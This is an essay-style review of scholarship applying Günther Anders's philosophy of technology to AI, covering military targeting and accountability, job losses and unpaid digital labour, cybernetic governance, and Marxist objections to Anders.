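In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic argue that killing has a moral weight that only a human being can understand, and that the laws of war assume someone capable of understanding it. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Heller cites a company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in object recognition, and he takes a claim of nearly 95 per cent certainty from a promotional video for a weapon detector meant for places such as shopping malls. Neither figure shows how well software would perform against an enemy who is hiding from it.

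The complaint about evidence is effective against Heller, but better evidence could one day answer it. The argument about moral weight would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. But in that case, Schwarz and Renic would have to explain why more civilians should die so that a human can decide.

Schwarz and Renic's reply doesn't mention Anders. It ends with a fear that flawed technology will deaden moral imagination, which sounds like him, but its arguments don't depend on his work. He might have recognised their complaint that Heller discusses soldiers' biases as though he were discussing a robot. It recalls the air force instructor who called the human being a "faulty construction". But the instructor faulted people for being unfit for the aircraft, whereas Heller faults them for killing civilians, something people condemned long before they had machines to compare themselves with.

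Some of the claims about unreliable AI are out of date. In her 2021 paper, Schwarz called the extensive use of AI in combat "an aspiration rather than a viable reality" and cited an experiment in which image software mistook a turtle for a rifle. By 2024, officers were approving targets that Project Maven had proposed. The 2025 reply still describes AI as valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed environments, which is no longer true of general-purpose models. The turtle experiment is weak evidence about present systems, but progress in other fields doesn't show that armies have solved the problem. A model that writes excellent software may still fail to recognise a surrender through smoke, especially if the enemy is trying to fool it, and militaries publish little about how often their targeting systems are wrong.

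Better AI would weaken the objection that machines make mistakes, but it could make moral atrophy worse. The more often a system is right, the less reason its operators have to check it, and the less practice they get at judging for themselves.

### Who sets the pace

Somebody has to decide that an officer should approve targets at such a rate. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler bases an objection to much of the debate on this point, arguing that any accountability gap AI creates comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in the technology. A US Navy captain answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. Likewise, a commander who authorises an AI system answers for what it does. If she can't reasonably predict its effects in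 a particular place, she shouldn't use it there.

Filler adds that detailed computer records can make it easier to hold people to account, since human decisions under stress are often opaque too. Refusing to use AI can also be wrong, because a commander who rejects a tool that could reasonably spare civilians accepts avoidable deaths to keep a clear conscience.

Filler nevertheless describes much the same temptation as Anders. Leaders can use a computer's output as a "moral car wash" and feel that the system authorised the violence. Filler also grants that moral judgement may atrophy when checklists and prompts replace it. The two disagree about whether clear responsibility is enough. A navy can punish the sleeping captain whether or not she can imagine what happened to the people on the other ship. Filler's rules can likewise establish who must answer for a strike, but that person may still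 have very little sense of what she is answering for. However, the Promethean gap can't explain why an army would want 80 approvals an hour instead of eight, which Filler attributes to the fear that a faster adversary will win.

Filler wants commanders to understand when a system is likely to fail, and institutions to build in friction through testing, legal review and limits on use. Most of this happens before an operation, because Filler doubts that a person can usefully intervene at the last second in very fast fighting. This is hard to reconcile with Schwarz's wish that someone should feel the weight of each decision. If a commander approves a category of targets in advance, nobody may ever consider the particular person the weapon kills. The commander has much longer than 45 seconds to think, but she may be deciding about thousands of people she will never see, even on a screen. Anders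 placed the engineers of the hydrogen bomb in a similar position.

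## Automated work, political power and the charge of blaming technology

### Three ways of being obsolete

Officers who approve targets that software has proposed still have their jobs, but they may have lost their say in what happens, or their old idea of what doing the job well means. Writers who apply Anders to AI tend to call both losses obsolescence, the same word they use for unemployment.

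People can suffer any one of these losses without the others. A translator whose clients switch to software has lost her job, but she can still vote, and she may still think her translations were better. A professor may keep his salary but have less say in how he lives, because his city uses software to allocate school places and nobody can tell him whom to complain to. A therapist who has begun to value speed over her patients' needs may keep her job and her seat on the city council, but she has lost the standard by which she used to judge her work. Her case is closest to what Anders meant by deserting to the machines, and to what Elke Schwarz's essay *Technological Totalitarianism* (Political Theology Network) calls "philosophical obsolescence".

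The English title of Anders's book makes it easier to confuse redundancy with being out of step with the times. Pollman explains that *Antiquiertheit* is an old-fashioned word even in German, and that the literal "antiquatedness" sounds unidiomatic in English. She finds "obsolescence" fitting because people now use it when they worry that their professional skills will lose their value. But "obsolescence" suggests redundancy, since an obsolete thing has usually been replaced, while an antiquated one may still be in use, like a steam locomotive on a heritage railway. The German word suggests someone out of step with the times, which is the part of Anders's thought that interests Pollman most. The book also covers subjects other than automation and jobs, including a long essay on television and another on *Waiting for Godot*.

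### Unpaid work and missing jobs

Anders's followers have written less about unemployment than about work that people do without noticing. Müller devotes a chapter of *Prometheanism*, subtitled "working toward a world without us", to "the unsalaried masses", whose use of their devices produces value for companies and earns them nothing. In a passage from the book that Nosthoff and Maschewski quote, he describes users who adapt their habits so that the machine can serve them better, and who thereby help to create a future "in which human contributions are no longer required".

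Anders had made a similar argument about broadcasting in 1956, when he described the television viewer as a peculiar kind of "homeworker". People who sewed gloves at home were paid something for their work, but the viewer has to buy the set, and in many countries pay for the programmes too, so he ends up paying to sell himself.

Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, compares this with the work of Dallas Smythe, a Canadian Marxist who was developing similar ideas at about the same time, probably without knowing of Anders. Smythe later called the television programme a "free lunch" that attracts an audience, whose attention the broadcaster sells to advertisers. Fuchs extends the argument to what he calls big data capitalism. Users of Facebook or Google supply their attention, but also posts, contacts and a record of their behaviour, which companies use to target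 advertisements. Marx argued that commodities hide the social relations between the people who produce them. Fuchs thinks that on social media the social relations hide the commodity, because users see their friends and don't see that anyone is selling anything.

Whether this counts as labour is debatable. Someone who spends the evening watching videos has no boss and can stop at any time. A shop that counts the people walking past its window also gets useful data from them, but few would say they work for the shop. Fuchs can still argue that users unknowingly give away something valuable, which may be true whether or not they are working.

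A company that makes its money from its users needs them, so they are not obsolete. Müller's subtitle avoids the contradiction by presenting people as needed first and obsolete later, as when an employee trains her replacement. Language models fit this sequence better than the social networks Fuchs was writing about in 2017. For example, an amateur plumber who once answered a stranger's question online has helped to train a chatbot that can now answer it.

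Employment figures give some idea of whether companies can already do without people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, the shortfall consists of workers whom employers never hired, rather than workers they laid off.

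The figure of 1.5 million measures the distance from a trend line, not the number of jobs AI has taken. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Two comparisons are more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by their exposure to AI. For the most exposed, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Higher interest rates could still explain some of this, since they may hurt software companies more than hospitals.

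These findings concern the loss of jobs and don't show that graduates have less political say or that they now judge themselves by the standards of machines. They also fit the word "antiquated" rather badly, because the newest arrivals miss out while older colleagues with supposedly outdated habits keep their jobs. Anders's assembly-line worker felt ashamed because he couldn't keep up with the machine, but a graduate whom nobody hires never works beside it. She may well feel worthless, as many unemployed people did before computers existed.

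Jobs and political power are connected, however. Irwin and Brown also report a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy. He thinks governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. They could use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling points out that workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions, so a job gives them some say as well as an income. But a job wouldn't necessarily protect their standards of good work. If an app timed a newly hired carer's visits, she might come to believe that the shortest visit was the best.

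### Government by feedback

Nosthoff and Maschewski are more concerned with people losing their say in politics. They connect Anders to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A thermostat, the usual example, compares a room's temperature with a setting that somebody has chosen and turns the heating on or off. More advanced systems can also revise their own settings. In government, officials or companies collect data on how people behave and adjust what they offer. People adapt to what is on offer, and data on their adapted behaviour guides the next adjustment. Other ways of arranging society never appear among the options, so nobody has to ban them.

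This leaves little room for political disagreement. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, whose *The Nerves of Government* appeared in 1963, thought of revolutions largely as intelligence failures by the governments that fell. On this view, a protest is useful information about a fault. But the protesters may want a different kind of government rather than a better-informed version of the present one. Nosthoff and Maschewski distinguish between attending something and having a part in it. A passenger who gives her bus four stars out of five is attending, but she has no part in deciding whether the city should spend its money on buses.

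Nosthoff and Maschewski end with a parable by Anders. A king dislikes his son's habit of leaving the roads and wandering across country to form his own opinion of the world, so he gives him a carriage and a horse. The king tells his son that he no longer needs to walk, but means that he is no longer allowed to, and as a result the son no longer can. For Anders, human beings have no fixed way of life and can use technology to arrange their world in many different ways. Nosthoff and Maschewski fear that present systems are using up this freedom while appearing to offer more choice.

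In two of their own examples, feedback systems did not replace politics, which suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. The British management theorist Stafford Beer tried to steer Chile's economy by cybernetic methods in the early 1970s, until the army overthrew the government and ended the experiment. Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned a data-driven district in Toronto, met local opposition, and withdrew in 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

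Nosthoff and Maschewski have better evidence about what can happen to people who avoid digital technology. They quote a 2013 book in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jared Cohen imagine a government register of "hidden people". Anyone without online profiles or a mobile subscription might attract suspicion and face stricter airport checks. Nosthoff and Maschewski treat the passage as tacit approval of this. It reads more like a prediction, but it does describe how refusing a technology can give the state a reason to scrutinize someone.

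In his letter to Klaus Eichmann, Anders wrote that the whole world was turning into a machine, in which people might count only as parts, raw material or waste. Schwarz suggests that the AI industry "might be" bringing this about. The industry needs energy and water for its data centres and everyone's data for its models. People join in reluctantly at first, then because it is convenient, and finally with enthusiasm, while staying out gets harder every year.

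The last part of this argument is the most persuasive, and many people who have tried to do without a smartphone will recognise it. The demand for resources is weaker evidence, because railways and steelworks also needed enormous amounts of coal, water and labour. Schwarz then follows Anders and Arendt in arguing that treating people as superfluous can lead to killing them, but data centres are no evidence for that. Anders said that technological totalitarianism had not yet arrived when he wrote, and Schwarz presents its arrival as something people can still resist.

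### Dawsey's objection

Dawsey, a historian who admires Anders, thinks his philosophy makes it hard to ask who owns a machine, as a socialist might. Marx had called the economy our fate, and Anders replied that technology had taken its place. He thought the important question was now what the factories made, not who owned them. He wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one.

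Dawsey objects that this leaves capitalism out of the explanation. Companies compete, try to profit from their workers' labour, and design machines for that purpose, but Anders traces workers' Promethean shame to mechanisation. Dawsey suspects him of technological fetishism, which means crediting machines with powers that belong to the social arrangements behind them. Dawsey also notes that Anders turned from class to the Promethean gap in the mid-1950s, when capitalism was unexpectedly prosperous, and he thinks that prosperity proved temporary.

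The gap also makes humanity look like a single agent. If everyone's imagination falls short of what people can produce, then the owner of a company and its cleaner share the same failing, which obscures the conflict between them. Finally, Dawsey asks who is supposed to resist. Many Marxists had regarded the factory as a school where workers learned solidarity, but Anders called the workplace the birthplace of the conformist, and he eventually stopped expecting opposition from the working class. Dawsey worries that Anders's ideas could therefore hinder the struggle for a freer society, although he poses much of this as questions he doesn't try to settle.

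The objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Treating humanity as one agent is reasonable for nuclear war, which could kill the owner and the cleaner alike, but much less so for job losses. When a company uses AI to avoid hiring graduates, its shareholders may gain what the graduates lose, and a general weakness of the human imagination doesn't explain why the company didn't give everyone a shorter working week instead.

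### Whether Anders forgot capitalism

Schwarz denies that Anders was a technological determinist, someone who thinks that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. She says he criticised people for complying with machines as much as he criticised the machines themselves, and that he always left room for a new beginning. This is a fair defence against the charge of determinism, but Dawsey could accept it and keep most of his objection, because blaming people in general for complying still puts the owner and the cleaner in the same position.

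Fuchs cites a passage that better answers the charge of blaming technology. In the 1956 volume, Anders argues that broadcasting makes politics harmless mainly because programmes are commodities, which must be pleasant to sell. Here he plainly blames the market. Elsewhere, Fuchs has to add the link to capitalism himself. Anders wrote that machines have an insatiable hunger for accumulation, and Fuchs explains that the machine is global capitalism. He may be right, but attributing capital's hunger to machines is exactly what Dawsey objects to.

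Pollman reports that Margret Lohmann, in her study of Anders, thinks he did this deliberately. She reads him as inverting Marx's account of the commodity for literary effect, presenting the hidden social relations as active forces. On this reading, when he says that machines dream of joining into one enormous machine, he is portraying the people and interests that connect them. The reading is attractive and suits a writer who also produced fables. But readers need to know Marx to recognize the social relations behind the machines, and Pollman notes that Anders only hinted at his philosophical predecessors. Someone who encounters his machines in an essay about chatbots may conclude that the machines are in charge.

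*Günther Anders' Theory of Media and Communication* (Marino, 2021) goes further and calls Anders a humanist Marxist, rejecting Dawsey's earlier description of him as a post-Marxist. Anders said that technology had become the subject of history, which sounds like determinism. Marino points to a similar sentence in *Capital*, where Marx says that in the mechanised factory the automaton is the subject and the workers are merely its conscious organs. In Marino's view, both men are describing an inversion in which people lose control of what they have made. The Marxists Anders opposed were those who assumed that more technology meant more progress.

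Marino also argues, plausibly, that capitalism shapes technology through its design. Dating apps earn money from data, advertising and continued use, and their makers design them accordingly. Several of the 18 users Marino interviewed found the resulting encounters "transactional" or "disposable". The interviews can't show whether the business model or the technology is responsible, since all the users were exposed to both. A comparison with an app run by a charity might help separate the two.

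Marino shows that Anders learned a lot from Marx and that one can combine their ideas. That doesn't quite answer Dawsey, because Marx also explains who owns the automaton and what the owner gets from it, and Anders often doesn't.

Anders thought workers could resist. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail describes his call for a "product strike", in which they would refuse to make a particular thing, whatever the pay. His precedent was the German workers who refused to produce armaments in 1917 and 1918. The proposal is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of the workplace, but it gives workers a specific action to take.

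A strike suits nuclear weapons better than AI. Strikers can agree that nobody should build a bomb, but the same language model may help a woman appeal against a parking fine and help an employer reject her job application. Strikers would have to object to particular uses of the model, which they may not control once it exists. Graduates whom employers never hired also cannot strike, because they have no work to withhold.

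### Anders as a forecaster

The publisher of the English translation calls Anders "eerily predictive of current debates" on the back cover, and Nosthoff and Maschewski praise his skill at prediction. Pollman is warier of such praise. She reads the Promethean gap partly as a way of understanding history. Anders thought that neither Auschwitz nor Hiroshima could be comprehended in isolation, and he used the gap, along with the division of labour, to consider them together. The bomb also changed his view of the past, because if nobody survives to remember an event, it might as well never have happened. Pollman complains that readers have often reduced these ideas to a prediction of the apocalypse.

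Anders wrote a lot about the end of the world, but he said that he had published his warnings "in order to prevent them from becoming true", and that nothing was more frightful than to be right. It seems odd to judge such warnings by their accuracy, since a successful one looks like a failed forecast. But if there is no catastrophe, his admirers can always credit the warning, so its not coming true is no evidence that it was wise.

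Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Anders only briefly, in a section on people who overestimate the risks of AI. She places his idea of antiquatedness in a long history of fears about new technology since the steam engine, and says that people now project a similar fear onto AI. She connects it with the "singularity", the hypothesis that machines will design ever more intelligent machines and leave people far behind. Spiegel thinks fiction has shaped such expectations, and she doubts that growing computing power is enough to fulfil them.

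Progress since 2024 has made that doubt less reassuring. In any case, Anders's argument never depended on machines that improve themselves, since a calculating machine in the 1950s was enough to make people feel antiquated. Fear of nuclear weapons is also a poor example of exaggerated fear, because the weapons could have killed most of the people who feared them.

Spiegel also lists dangers she thinks people underestimate, such as the loss of privacy and automated decisions nobody can explain. Anders wrote an essay called "The Obsolescence of Privacy" in 1958.
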